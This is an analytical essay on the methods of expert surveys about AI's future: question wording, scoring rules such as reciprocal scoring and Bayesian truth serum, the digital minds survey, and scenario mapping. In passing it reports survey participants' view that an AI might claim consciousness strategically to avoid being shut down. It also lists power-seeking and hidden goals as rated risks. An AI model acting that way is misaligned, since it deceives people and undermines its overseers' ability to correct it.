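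That defence would work if panelists expected a nearly unanimous and correct vote, but they had little apparent reason to, since respondents already disagreed about the present. The same author reported that some respondents thought the slow scenario had come true by 2025. At least one panelist also misread the question, writing in the discussion that they had taken it to be about the chance that a scenario would get the most votes. Panelist A, who is sure of a 30% share, would answer 0 to that question if "moderate" were sure to get more. An unknown part of the 23% therefore probably comes from answers to a different question.

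By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the paper to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording is accurate but less useful to a reader who wants to know how likely experts think rapid progress is.

Bouchard objected first to the scenarios. The slow one already describes AI that can do much of the work of programmers and personal assistants, and panelists had no option for less progress. Bouchard considered it close to human-level AI and worried that presenting it as the slowest possibility would raise people's expectations. The LEAP author answered that the slow scenario would be the "best matching" one for any slower outcome, that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse, and that other LEAP questions allow for very low progress. The author agreed that the published results should have included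 the words "best matching".

Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, argued that a strong effect of this kind would have made the answers inconsistent with panelists' answers to other questions. Tereick also thought that if panelists had found the slow scenario wildly ambitious, they would have given it more than 28% of the votes. Bouchard replied that nobody can measure the effect of a wording from the answers to that wording alone. Bouchard is right, but that doesn't show the effect was large. To measure the effect, the institute would have to give some panelists a version with a fourth, slower scenario and compare the results.

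### A vote on whether general AI exists

In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute improved how it asked about a vote. Panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If the question about the rapid scenario were asked this way, panelist A would answer 0% and panelist B 30%, which would show how their beliefs differ.

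*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote in the same post summarises the definition more strictly, requiring the system to beat "the top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks, which is a much higher standard than the 90th percentile.

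The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority would agree before 2100. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. An expert who gave exactly the median answers would put the chance of a majority agreeing by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so it would be wrong to report that such an expert thinks AGI is as likely as not by then.

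These dates are forecasts of when most experts will agree that such a system exists, which might be years after it is built. Experts could disagree for a long time about whether an AI can do 90% of a lawyer's non-physical tasks better than a very good lawyer. A majority rule also turns small differences of opinion into large differences in the answer. Someone who is sure that support will level off at 49% should answer 0%, while someone who is sure that it will reach 51% should answer 100%.

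### Rewarding forecasts of another group's forecast

Panelists who forecast the limitations of AI systems in 2030 must wait until 2031 for a score. Waiting may not help with some questions about AI character, because neither an event nor a later vote will give a trustworthy answer. Murphy and colleagues plan to explore ways of scoring panelists against one another's answers, though they used none in the first three waves. One candidate is reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021.

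The organisers divide the forecasters into two groups. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast, and closer predictions earn higher rewards. Suppose the question is how likely the first human-level AI is to be an enlarged language model, and the second group's median is 60%. If predictions are scored by squared error, someone in the first group who answered 55% has an error of 25, and someone who answered 90% has an error of 900.

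This can encourage accuracy even though nobody checks the answers against what actually happens. Forecasters can't see the other group's work, but they know its members are capable and have the same evidence and incentive. The most sensible way to predict that group's answer is therefore to study the evidence carefully themselves. Murphy and colleagues cite the 2021 work as finding that combined expert forecasts of this kind proved accurate in hindsight. Researchers can check accuracy only on questions that events eventually settle, so they have to assume that the method works equally well on the others.

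The method assumes that the other group is competent and trying to find the truth, and that the evidence is the easiest thing for the two groups to coordinate on. If everyone expects everyone else to say 50%, both groups will say 50% and receive perfect scores without thinking about AI.

Reciprocal scoring can also penalize people for reporting what they know. An engineer who has seen a laboratory's confidential test results might have good reason to put the chance of an enlarged language model at 90%. If the engineer expects the other group, which hasn't seen the results, to say 60%, then answering 60% will score best, and the survey will miss the engineer's information. A narrow interquartile range under reciprocal scoring would also be poor evidence that experts agree, because the rule rewards them for guessing the middle.

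### Rewarding answers that are more common than predicted

Drazen Prelec took a different approach in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Respondents answer a multiple-choice question with their own opinion and also predict what percentage of people will choose each option. Each respondent's score has two parts:

score = ln(actual share for the chosen answer / average predicted share for it) + a score for the accuracy of the respondent's own predictions

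In this formula, ln is the natural logarithm, and the average is a geometric mean, which multiplies the predictions together instead of adding them. The first part is positive if the respondent's answer is more common than people predicted and negative if it is less common. The second part is zero for a perfect prediction and becomes more negative as the prediction gets worse.

Suppose that 100 experts say whether poor metacognition will be a serious limitation in 2030. Forty answer yes and predict that 35% of the group will say yes. The other 60 answer no and predict that 20% will say yes. The geometric means of the predictions are about 25% for yes and 74% for no, and the scores are:

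| | Answered yes | Answered no |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share | 40% | 60% |
| Average predicted share | 25% | 74% |
| First part of the score | ln(0.40 / 0.25) = +0.47 | ln(0.60 / 0.74) = −0.20 |
| Second part of the score | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Total | +0.46 | −0.31 |

The minority wins because its members answered yes, and people underestimated how many experts would do so. If the experts had earned points for choosing the most popular answer, the majority would have won.

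Experts have an incentive to be honest because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. In the example, experts who believe yes expect 35% of the group to agree with them, while the rest of the group expects 20%. Those who believe yes therefore expect it to be more common than the average prediction, so yes looks like their best answer. Experts who believe no expect the others to slightly overestimate the number of yes answers, so no looks best to them. Prelec proved that, under certain assumptions, respondents can't expect to score higher by lying if everyone else tells the truth.

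The assumptions are demanding. The group must be large, its members must start from the same background beliefs, and each of them must treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who knows that their view is unusual breaks the last assumption. Suppose an expert believes the answer is yes but has learned from colleagues that only 15% of the group will say yes, while most people will predict 25%. The expert can then expect a score of ln(0.15 / 0.25), or −0.51, for answering yes and about ln(0.85 / 0.74), or +0.14, for answering no, so joining the majority gives the higher expected score.

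Publishing results would weaken the incentive too. After a wave in which 40% said yes, panelists would probably predict about 40% in the next. If the share stayed the same, the first part of the score would be ln(0.40 / 0.40), which is zero, and an honest answer would score no higher than a dishonest one. The method therefore suits a single survey better than a panel like LEAP, whose members see one another's results. A group of panelists could also cheat by agreeing to answer yes while predicting few yes votes, although their poor predictions would reduce their gain.

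The method can reward experts only for honesty. If almost all of them sincerely believe that a system understands what it writes, they can answer honestly and still be wrong.

An expert with a correct but unpopular view has a different best answer under each rule. LEAP rewards this expert for predicting how many colleagues will have adopted the view by the time of the vote, and reciprocal scoring for predicting what others think now. Prelec's method rewards stating the unpopular view, but only if it is more common than people expect. The institute could preserve such views by also asking panelists what they believe, without scoring the answer. It already does this for a question about AI's impact on society by 2040, where it offers prizes only for the written reasons.

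## Surveys that assume the system exists and ask what it is like

When LEAP's panelists forecast the limitations of AI systems in 2030, they could assume that AI systems would exist then. Naming a year works less well for human-level or conscious AI, which might not exist by that year or ever. Researchers can instead ask respondents to suppose that such a system exists and to say what it is like. In principle, experts who disagree about whether the system will ever exist can still give the same answer.

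Respondents can interpret the assumption in different ways. Suppose an expert believes that conscious AI would take fifty years of deliberate research, and is asked in a survey to assume that it exists by 2040. The expert could treat the assumption as evidence, and conclude that consciousness was easier to produce than they thought and probably emerged by accident. Or they could keep their other beliefs and imagine that a laboratory somehow finished the research early, in which case people created the system on purpose. A conditional probability requires treating the assumption as evidence. This is harder for people who think the system is unlikely to exist by then, because they have to revise more of their beliefs.

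A deadline also leaves the exact date open, and the system's traits may depend on that date:

P(trait, given arrival by 2040) = the sum, over each year up to 2040, of P(trait, given arrival in that year) × P(arrival in that year, given arrival by 2040)

Suppose two experts consider only two possible arrival years for conscious AI, 2028 and 2038. They agree that the probability that people will have created it on purpose is 10% if it arrives in 2028 and 60% if it arrives in 2038. One expert thinks 2028 is four times as likely as 2038 and answers 20%. The other thinks 2038 is four times as likely and answers 50%. Their answers about what the system will be like differ by 30 points, even though they disagree only about when it will arrive. A survey could avoid this by specifying a single year of arrival instead of a deadline.

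### The digital minds survey

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) used this design to ask about digital minds, meaning computer systems with subjective experience. They surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 experts on AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academic specialists, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. The median participant took 68 minutes. Most reported some connection to communities that take conscious AI seriously, such as effective altruism. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that the sample probably over-represents people who consider digital minds likely or important.

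They defined a digital mind as any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, including simulated brains as well as AI. They asked participants to count only systems that could be benefited or harmed at least roughly as much as a typical human, so a chatbot with only faint experience would not qualify.

Several questions did not assume that digital minds would exist. The median participant gave a 90% chance that they are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will eventually create one. The middle half of the answers spanned 17 percentage points on the first question and 20 on the second. The median estimate of the chance that the first digital mind would exist was 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

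For most of the remaining questions, Caviola and Saad told participants to assume that the first digital mind is an AI system based on machine learning and created by 2040. These questions covered how fast the number of digital minds would grow, who would make them, what they would claim, whether their lives would go well and how the public would react. Because participants were assuming a machine learning system, their answers don't apply to simulated brains.

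Caviola and Saad asked about construction separately, without the assumption. Participants estimated whether each type of system could have subjective experience in principle, and then divided 100% among the possibilities for the first digital mind:

| Type of system | Could have subjective experience (median) | Will be the first digital mind (median) | Will be the first digital mind (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
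| Machine learning system | 70% | 50% | 47.1% |
| Brain simulation | 88% | 15% | 18.0% |
| Other, such as brain-inspired or quantum hardware | 85% | 10% | 12.2% |
| Nobody will ever create one | – | 20% | 24.5% |

Participants thought brain simulations were the most likely to be conscious, but that the first conscious system would most likely be a machine learning system. They explained that machine learning systems already exist and attract far more investment, while large brain simulation projects have failed to meet their goals. Some also thought developers might make a machine learning system conscious by accident while trying to make it more capable.

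Participants could answer "never", so these averages still include the probability that digital minds will not arrive. Dividing each of the other three averages by their total removes that probability and gives about 61% for machine learning, 23% for brain simulations and 16% for other systems. This calculation gives more weight to participants who are more confident that digital minds will exist. A survey that lists every possibility, including that the system never arrives, can therefore produce a conditional forecast without asking anyone to imagine that the system has arrived.

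### What digital minds would be like and what they would claim

All the results below rest on the assumption about 2040 and describe the world ten years after the first digital mind:

| Question | Median | Average | Width of the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of digital minds designed for humanlike conversation with people | 10% | 30.9% | 67 points |
| Share that people created with the intention of making a digital mind | 37% | 43.6% | 85 points |
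| Share of conversational AI systems that systematically and falsely claim to have subjective experience | 14% | 25.7% | 34 points |
| Share of digital minds that systematically and falsely deny having it | 11.5% | 23.0% | 29 points |
| Chance that at least 10,000 digital minds consistently claim to have positive or negative experiences | 88% | 76.2% | Not published |
| Chance that at least 10,000 consistently claim to deserve legal protection from harm | 80% | 68.8% | Not published |
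| Chance that at least 10,000 consistently claim to deserve civil rights | 70% | 57.4% | Not published |

Very few participants gave an answer near the median of 37% for intentional creation. One large group expected almost no digital minds to be created on purpose, another expected almost all of them to be, and a smaller group answered about 50%. People in the first group tended to see consciousness as a side effect of building systems for other purposes. Others argued that once scientists understand how consciousness arises, companies will produce it deliberately, for example because customers want companions that really feel something.

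Participants also disagreed about how many digital minds would have a conversational role. About a third expected most to have one, and many others expected almost none to. Those who expected few thought that most digital minds would do specialised work that didn't require talking to people, and that each person might want only one companion.

The high figures for claims about experience and rights depend on the threshold of 10,000. The median participant expected digital minds to match the combined welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one. If there were a billion digital minds, 10,000 would be one in 100,000, and participants pointed out that a few companion apps could supply enough to meet the threshold. As with Grace and colleagues' questions about "at least some" systems, answers to these questions are weak evidence about a typical digital mind.

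The questions about false claims avoid this problem because participants estimated shares, but the 14% is hard to interpret. It is a share of all conversational AI systems, including any that are conscious and so can't falsely claim to be. If 10% of these systems are conscious, 14% of the total is about 16% of the unconscious ones, and if 80% are conscious, it is 70%. Caviola and Saad note that they don't know what proportion participants assumed were conscious.

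Many of the written reasons were about training. Companies currently train language models not to say that they are conscious, partly to avoid public discomfort and regulation, and the same training could make real digital minds deny their experiences. But a system might learn to claim consciousness from human writing in its training data, or claim it strategically to avoid being shut down. Other participants thought that users would demand honesty, or that advanced systems would understand themselves well enough to report accurately.

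Participants noted that no reliable test for consciousness exists, so it would be hard to tell which claims are false. The lack of a test also makes it hard to judge whether digital minds' lives would be good or bad overall. The median answer was slightly positive, at 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, while 20% of participants expected these lives to be bad overall. Optimists thought developers would design digital minds to be happy, and pessimists worried about suffering during training and about people who treat conscious systems as tools.

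### How views on timing entered the answers

Several participants wrote that their views on AI timelines had informed their estimates of when digital minds would arrive. Some mentioned the pace of AI progress, and others said they expected AGI either soon or not for a long time. It is reasonable to rely on such views when estimating an arrival date. The assumption about 2040 was meant to make these views matter less in the later questions, but the written comments suggest that it only partly succeeded.

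The clearest example is the question about how fast the number of digital minds would grow. One reason for expecting fast growth was the question's assumption that the first digital mind is created by 2040. If that happens, digital minds are presumably easy to make or a by-product of ordinary AI progress, so many more should follow quickly. This is the right way to treat a conditional question, but it means that the short median times apply to worlds where digital minds are easy to make. They may be a poor guide to what would happen if the first one arrived in 2080 after decades of failure.

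Participants also approached the same question differently. Some averaged over scenarios that varied in how radically AI had transformed the world by 2040. Others chose a single scenario, such as one in which nobody bans digital minds and companies profit from making them. Two people could therefore accept the same assumption and still picture different worlds, partly because of their views on AI timelines.

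The groups also differed in how likely they thought the assumption was. The median estimate of the chance of a digital mind by 2040 was about 50% among the digital minds researchers and the experts on AI research and policy, 35% among the philosophers and other academics, and 15% among the seven forecasters. The assumption also required the first digital mind to be a machine learning system, so the median forecaster was answering questions about a scenario they gave at most a 15% chance.

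Participants misjudged how likely their own group considered arrival by 2040. Caviola and Saad asked them to predict the group's median estimate and based part of their payment on accuracy, much as in reciprocal scoring. The experts on AI research and policy predicted 32% on average, 18 points below their group's actual median.

Fewer people answered the questions that used the assumption. Where Caviola and Saad give a number, 45 to 57 participants answered each of these questions, compared with 64 to 66 for the questions about possibility, eventual creation and arrival before AGI. People who found the assumed world hard to imagine may have been more likely to skip these questions, which would bias the results towards those who found it plausible. But fatigue or difficulty may explain the drop, since the survey was long and a difficult philosophical question that did not use the assumption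 received only 50 answers.

Caviola and Saad suggest that future surveys explore several assumptions, such as AGI arriving by a certain year. Researchers could test the effect of timing by asking the same people about a digital mind that arrives in 2030 and one that arrives in 2060. Experts on AI risk have already answered paired questions in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where 272 of them estimated how severe various harms would be under two scenarios, one of which assumed cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

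### Five scenarios with five dates

Researchers can also learn what experts expect AI to be like by describing several possible systems and asking only when each will arrive. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) did this in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, which surveyed attendees of three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and received 164 complete responses. They defined "transformative AI" as AI that replaces people in at least half of all economically useful work, but left the term out of the questionnaire. Instead, they asked when AI would be able to do a given percentage of the tasks that people are currently paid to do, at least as well as a typical human.

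In three scenarios, AI systems could do the tasks collectively, so a large set of specialised programs would count. In the other two, a single "broadly capable" system had to do them. For each scenario, respondents gave the number of years until the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%:

| Share of human tasks | What does them | Median years to a 50% chance | People who in effect answered "never" |
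|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | AI systems collectively | 10 | 5 |
| 90% | AI systems collectively | 25 | 6 |
| 90% | One broadly capable system | 32.5 | 8 |
| 99% | AI systems collectively | 50 | 15 |
| 99% | One broadly capable system | 50 | 15 |

The scenarios differ mostly in degree. A set of systems that can do 90% of human tasks has fewer limits than one that can do 50%, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues didn't ask which tasks would remain. One respondent might have expected the last 10% to be plumbing and nursing, and another, original research.

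The scenarios differ in kind only in whether they involve one system or many, and on this point the dates give some information about how respondents expected AI to be built. A single broadly capable system that can do 90% of human tasks also satisfies the collective scenario, so the collective scenario can't come true later. If everyone had expected a single general system to reach that level first, both scenarios would have had the same date. The median date for the single system was 7.5 years later, which suggests that many respondents expected a collection of AI systems to be able to do most paid work before any one system could.

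For 99% of tasks, the two medians are the same. But when Gruetzemacher and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each person's answers and combined the distributions, the forecast date for the single system was later than for the other scenario, by about six years for 99% of tasks and about eight years for 90%. The published results don't show how many people gave the same date for both scenarios, which would better measure how many expected a general system to come first.

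They also included no scenario in which a broadly capable system could do only 50% of human tasks, because they did not think such a system was feasible. A respondent who expected AI to become general long before it became very capable could not express that view.

This survey did not ask respondents to assume that the system already existed, so every date also reflects their uncertainty about whether and when AI would become so capable. A more direct question could have asked them to suppose that AI can do 90% of human tasks, and then to estimate how likely it is that one system can do them all.

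### Building scenarios from rated conditions

Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote their scenarios before asking anyone about them. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, had experts rate the parts of possible futures, and then assembled scenarios from the ratings. They adapted a technique called general morphological analysis, which works like this:

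1. The researchers divide the subject into dimensions, such as how AI systems will be built, and give each dimension three or four possible conditions, such as current methods, entirely new methods or a hybrid. Kilian and colleagues used 14 dimensions.
2. Experts rate how likely each condition is, and how strongly it would affect society and security if it occurred. The researchers average the ratings.
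3. The researchers pair each condition with the others and remove pairs that contradict each other, a step called cross-consistency assessment.
4. They average the scores of the two conditions in each remaining pair, which gives the pair its own likelihood and impact.
5. A clustering algorithm groups pairs with similar scores. The researchers choose how many groups they want.
6. They assign each condition to the group where it scores highest, and write a story that connects the conditions in each group.

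The question about impact, like the questions about digital minds, assumes that a condition has occurred. Kilian and colleagues received 79 surveys on likelihood but 42 on impact. They suggest that many experts lacked confidence in their answers about impact because these required speculation and "what if" reasoning. The respondents came from AI companies, universities, risk research groups and online forums. Some had only a basic knowledge of AI safety, and their ratings varied widely.

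Four of the dimensions, with the average likelihood ratings, were:

| Dimension | Conditions and their ratings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Capability and generality | Little better than in 2022 (27%); moderate (62%); many interacting AI systems that become highly capable (66%); AGI (51%) | 206% |
| Method | Current methods (50%); entirely new methods (60%); a hybrid (72%) | 182% |
| Most serious technical risk | Failure to give AI the right goals (74%); power-seeking (65%); hidden goals that differ from the ones developers trained for (57%) | 196% |
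| Arrival of high-level AI | Within 20 years (42%); in 20 to 40 years (66%); later (43%) | 151% |

Respondents rated power-seeking much higher in Kilian and colleagues' survey than in Grace and colleagues' survey, but the questions differed. Kilian and colleagues asked whether power-seeking would be the most prevalent and dangerous problem, not just whether some systems would seek power.

Kilian and colleagues chose to make four groups, which became four scenarios:

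| Scenario | What the AI is like | Arrival of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Systems stay limited for decades while scattered groups explore new methods | After more than 40 years |
| Accelerating Change | Moderately general systems from several competing companies change society faster than institutions can adapt | In 20 to 40 years |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | General ability emerges from many limited systems that communicate with one another | In 20 to 40 years |
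| Emergence | AGI built with current methods suddenly becomes far more capable under the control of one company or government | Within 20 years |

They considered Emergence the least likely of the four and the most consequential. Shadow Intelligent Networks is the most unusual picture of what AI might be like, and resembles David Krueger's idea of many networks that sometimes act as one. Respondents rated interacting systems the most likely of the four capability conditions, so the method drew attention to a possibility that a survey about "the first AGI" could easily miss.

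### Why the ratings are not probabilities

In *Scenario mapping advanced AI risk*, a request for participants, Kilian wrote that the project was meant to explore many combinations of conditions, including speculative ones, and perhaps find scenarios nobody had considered. Kilian added that it was "not for prediction or forecast", and in a reply to a reader called the survey "rather ambiguous".

The numbers confirm that readers shouldn't treat the ratings as probabilities. The three arrival periods barely overlap, so their probabilities should add up to roughly 100%, but their ratings add up to 151%. Only one technical risk can be the most serious, yet all three received more than 50%. Some conditions in other dimensions can be true together. Kilian and colleagues told respondents to rate each condition independently, but nevertheless describe the 66% rating for arrival in 20 to 40 years as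 "almost 70 percent probability".

Averaging the ratings makes them even less like probabilities. In one of the paper's examples, AGI has a likelihood of 51% and a competitive, moderately fast transition has 55%, so the pair is given their average, 53%. But the probability that both happen can't be higher than that of the less likely one, 51%. If the two were independent, it would be about 28%.

The consistency check also seems to have removed very few pairs. Kilian and colleagues report 47 conditions and 1,120 final pairs, but their table lists only 46 conditions, which can form 981 pairs across different dimensions. Adding three superintelligence conditions from the appendix brings the total to 1,119. The check therefore probably removed only pairs within the same dimension. If so, it kept the pair that combines AI that barely improves with AI that becomes superintelligent within days.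 These conditions contradict each other, but averaging their ratings gives the pair a likelihood of 36%.

Clustering cannot fix this, because the algorithm groups pairs by their scores, not by what the conditions mean. Two conditions can end up in the same scenario because respondents found them about equally likely and important, even if no respondent thought they belonged together. The scenario with AGI from current methods also has the earliest date, but the grouping is only weak evidence that experts expect such a system to come early.

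The choice of dimensions also matters. According to *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), one limitation of scenario analysis is that it offers no guidance on how to choose and combine the forces that shape the future, so the results depend heavily on the participants' expertise. Kilian and colleagues included no dimension for whether AI systems can explain their decisions truthfully, so none of their four scenarios is built around an answer to that question.

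To turn the scenarios into forecasts, researchers would have to ask experts how likely one condition is if another is true. Kilian mentioned conditional probabilities as an alternative to averaging. But with 46 conditions, each expert would have to judge 981 pairs, which would take more than eight hours even at 30 seconds per pair.

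## Experiments on the wording of questions

Researchers can measure a framing effect by randomly dividing respondents into groups and giving each group a different wording. If the groups are large, they should hold similar opinions on average, so a clear difference between their answers must come from the wording. Grace and colleagues did this in 2023 for questions about dates, research priorities and the risk of extinction, but not for their questions about character. There is no well-known experiment on the wording of questions about AI's character, so the best evidence comes from experiments on other subjects, including the weather, job applications and medical diagnoses.

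### Questions about dates and extinction

The largest difference came from two ways of describing a similar level of ability. The 2047 forecast for HLMI was about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Another group's combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116 of machines that can do every occupation better and more cheaply. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet the two forecasts were also more than sixty years apart in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

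Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they point to two differences between the versions. The people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and those asked about occupations did not. The people asked about occupations also first answered extra questions, giving dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then naming a job that would be among the last to be automated. In their preprint, the researchers add two possible misreadings, based on their experience of testing the questions. Respondents may think of an occupation, but not a task, as including physical work. They may also take "full automation" to mean that employers have replaced their workers, although the question included the instruction "think feasibility, not adoption".

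The second misreading is easy to make. Sarma and colleagues write in their RAND review that the forecast for occupations requires economic deployment as well as capability, although the question's instructions excluded deployment. Language models drafted most of the review and human researchers checked it, and apparently both missed that instruction.

The two versions differ in several ways, so the experiment can't show which difference matters. A second experiment changed only the format. For the question about tasks, 875 people gave the number of years until the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while 837 people gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. The 50% point was 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight when calculating the familiar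 date of 2047.

Some changes in wording make little difference. When Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, half of the 1,329 respondents saw an extra example of such research, on bias in AI models. The two groups gave almost the same answers (p = 0.564).

Three wordings of a question about extinction produced smaller differences than the questions about dates:

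| Cause of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Average | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The medians exaggerate the effect. People tend to give round numbers, so when the share who answered 10% or more rose from 47% to 51%, the median jumped from 5% to 10%. The averages differ by only 3.2 points, but chance alone would rarely produce even that difference in samples of this size. The question about control should not have received higher answers, because losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances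 in general. Some respondents may have read the question about control as asking how likely extinction would be if people could not control AI.

Members of the public can be far more sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study of existential risk by Ezra Karger and colleagues, in which college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the question. (A factor of a million separates 5% from 1 in 20 million.) The estimates were much lower when the question included example odds of other unlikely events. Grace and colleagues think that AI researchers might show a similar effect but that their quantitative training may reduce it. Most trait questions are less susceptible to such large changes, because an answer of 50% could fall by a factor of a million only if the respondent came to think the trait almost impossible. Questions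 about rare behaviour, such as a system's attempt to seize control of a government, would be more susceptible.

### How the list of options affects probabilities

Partition dependence is the tendency for people's probabilities to move towards equal shares of the possibilities they have in mind. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003), Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week. This wording suggests two possibilities, that Sunday will be hotter or that it won't, so an equal share is 50%. They asked others how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven possibilities, so an equal share is 14%. Across three questions of this kind, 49% of the people given the second type of wording answered with an equal share of the longer list of possibilities, compared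 with 19% of those given the first.

The effect also appeared when people had some relevant information. Respondents learned that a company would offer jobs to 10 of 100 applicants, and they read part of a recommendation letter for one of them. The median estimate of this applicant's chances was 40% when the wording suggested two outcomes and 23% when it suggested a comparison with the other applicants.

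These experiments were small, with between 42 and 144 people each. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of them with 603 Americans recruited online. Most of the effects appeared again but were weaker, and two tests did not consistently support the original findings. One was about whether a particular company's shares would rise more than those of 29 others. The other let people choose between $10 for certain and a $50 bet on the same event. In 2003, 23% took the bet under one wording and 11% under the other, but 21% and 24% did in the repetition.

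A simple formula makes the results easier to compare. In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), Fox and Robert Clemen suggest that people start from equal shares and then adjust too little towards what they believe. If so, an answer is a weighted average:

stated probability = w × equal share + (1 − w) × belief

Here w is the weight on the equal share, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the list determines the answer). Random groups hold the same beliefs on average, so w is the difference between their average answers divided by the difference between the equal shares. Ding and Feldman's averages imply these weights:

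| Event | Equal share under each wording | Average answer under each wording | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50% or 14% | 31.9% or 26.7% | 0.15 |
| A particular team wins a lacrosse title | 50% or 14% | 27.7% or 25.1% | 0.08 |
| A particular share price rises most | 50% or 3% | 19.8% or 18.0% | 0.04 |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 50% or 71% | 56.8% or 66.9% | 0.47 |
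| The applicant gets a job offer | 50% or 10% | 59.9% or 47.5% | 0.31 |

The weights vary too much for a single figure to correct every survey. In five studies, Fox and Clemen found that the bias is smaller among people who know more about the subject, but that even leading experts in decision analysis show it. AI researchers' knowledge of existing systems should reduce the bias in their answers about the next few years, but it may help less with questions about the first human-level AI, which they know much less about.

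### "Not a language model" as one option or three

Suppose an expert believes there is a 45% chance that the first human-level AI will be a language model and a 55% chance that it won't be. Suppose also that the expert puts a weight of 0.3 on equal shares, about the same as in the job-offer question. A survey could offer two options, "a language model" and "not a language model". It could instead split "not a language model" into three, such as a neural network of another kind, a system based mainly on explicit rules, and anything else. With four options, each equal share is 25%, so the expert would give "a language model" 0.3 × 25 + 0.7 × 45, or 39%. Splitting "a language model" into three has the opposite effect:

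| Options offered | Language model, total | Not a language model, total |
|---|---|---|
| One of each | 46.5% | 53.5% |
| "Not a language model" split into three | 39% | 61% |
| "A language model" split into three | 54% | 46% |

The expert has the same belief in all three rows, yet the answers span 15 points and differ on which outcome is more likely. If the weight were 0.1, the answers would span only 5 points.

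The same effect could have changed the results of a real survey. Caviola and Saad asked participants to divide 100% among four possibilities for the first digital mind, and the average for "other" systems was 12.2%. Splitting "other" into three options would have raised its equal share from one in four to three in six. With a weight of 0.1 on the equal share, the total for "other" would have risen to about 15%, and with a weight of 0.3, to about 20%.

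Splitting an option can have the opposite effect when respondents must choose just one. The same expert, who gives "not a language model" 55%, would choose it from a list of two. If the list split that 55% into 20%, 20% and 15%, the expert would choose "a language model", because its 45% would then be the largest share. The expert has answered both questions correctly, so this isn't a bias. The longer list would therefore make language models look less likely in a survey that asks for probabilities, but more popular in one that asks for a first choice. Sandberg and Bostrom's nearly even split of 8, 12 and 12 answers isn't evidence of partition dependence, because their respondents circled one option and gave no probabilities.

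### Spelling out the possibilities

The wording of a question can also draw attention to particular possibilities, as a list of options does. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) showed that people judge an event to be more likely when its description spells out what it includes, which researchers call the unpacking effect. On average, students gave a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes. Other students judged the parts separately and gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, for a total of 73%. Spelling out the alternative to an event makes the event seem less likely.

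Experts are susceptible to this effect even on subjects they deal with every day. Witteman, Renooij and Koele (2007), in *Medicine in words and numbers*, sent descriptions of patients to Dutch family doctors, and 86 replied. For three of the patients, some doctors rated the probability of two named diagnoses and "other", while the rest rated a longer list in which "other" was split into three more named diagnoses and a smaller "other". A patient could have only one of the illnesses, so each doctor's probabilities for a patient should have added up to 100%. They added up to more, and the excess was larger with the longer list.

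The doctors marked each diagnosis on its own scale, so they could raise the probability of one without lowering another. A survey that makes respondents divide 100% among the possibilities would hide the excess, because any probability added to the named possibilities would be taken from the rest. Fox and Clemen connect partition dependence with older experiments on fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways a system can fail. When researchers removed some of the branches, people moved too little of the missing probability to the branch for all other causes. In an AI survey with a broad "other" box, respondents who expect a kind of AI that the list omits may likewise give "other" too little probability.

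The effect could also occur in a question with no list of answers. Researchers could ask how likely the first human-level AI is to be "something other than a language model", or how likely it is to be "a simulated brain, a network trained mainly on video, a system based on explicit rules or anything else other than a language model". Both descriptions cover the same systems, but the longer one would probably get higher probability estimates because it reminds people of specific alternatives.

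More detail can also lower an estimate. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* examines cases where people judge an outcome less likely after learning several ways it could happen and the probability of each. In six experiments, at least part of the effect came from a small share of participants who gave very low answers. Some participants did not realise what the total probability was, and the effect shrank when the researchers helped people understand the figures. A survey that lists three routes to a new kind of AI might therefore raise estimates, but it might lower them if it also puts "10%" beside each route.

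### Detailed scenarios

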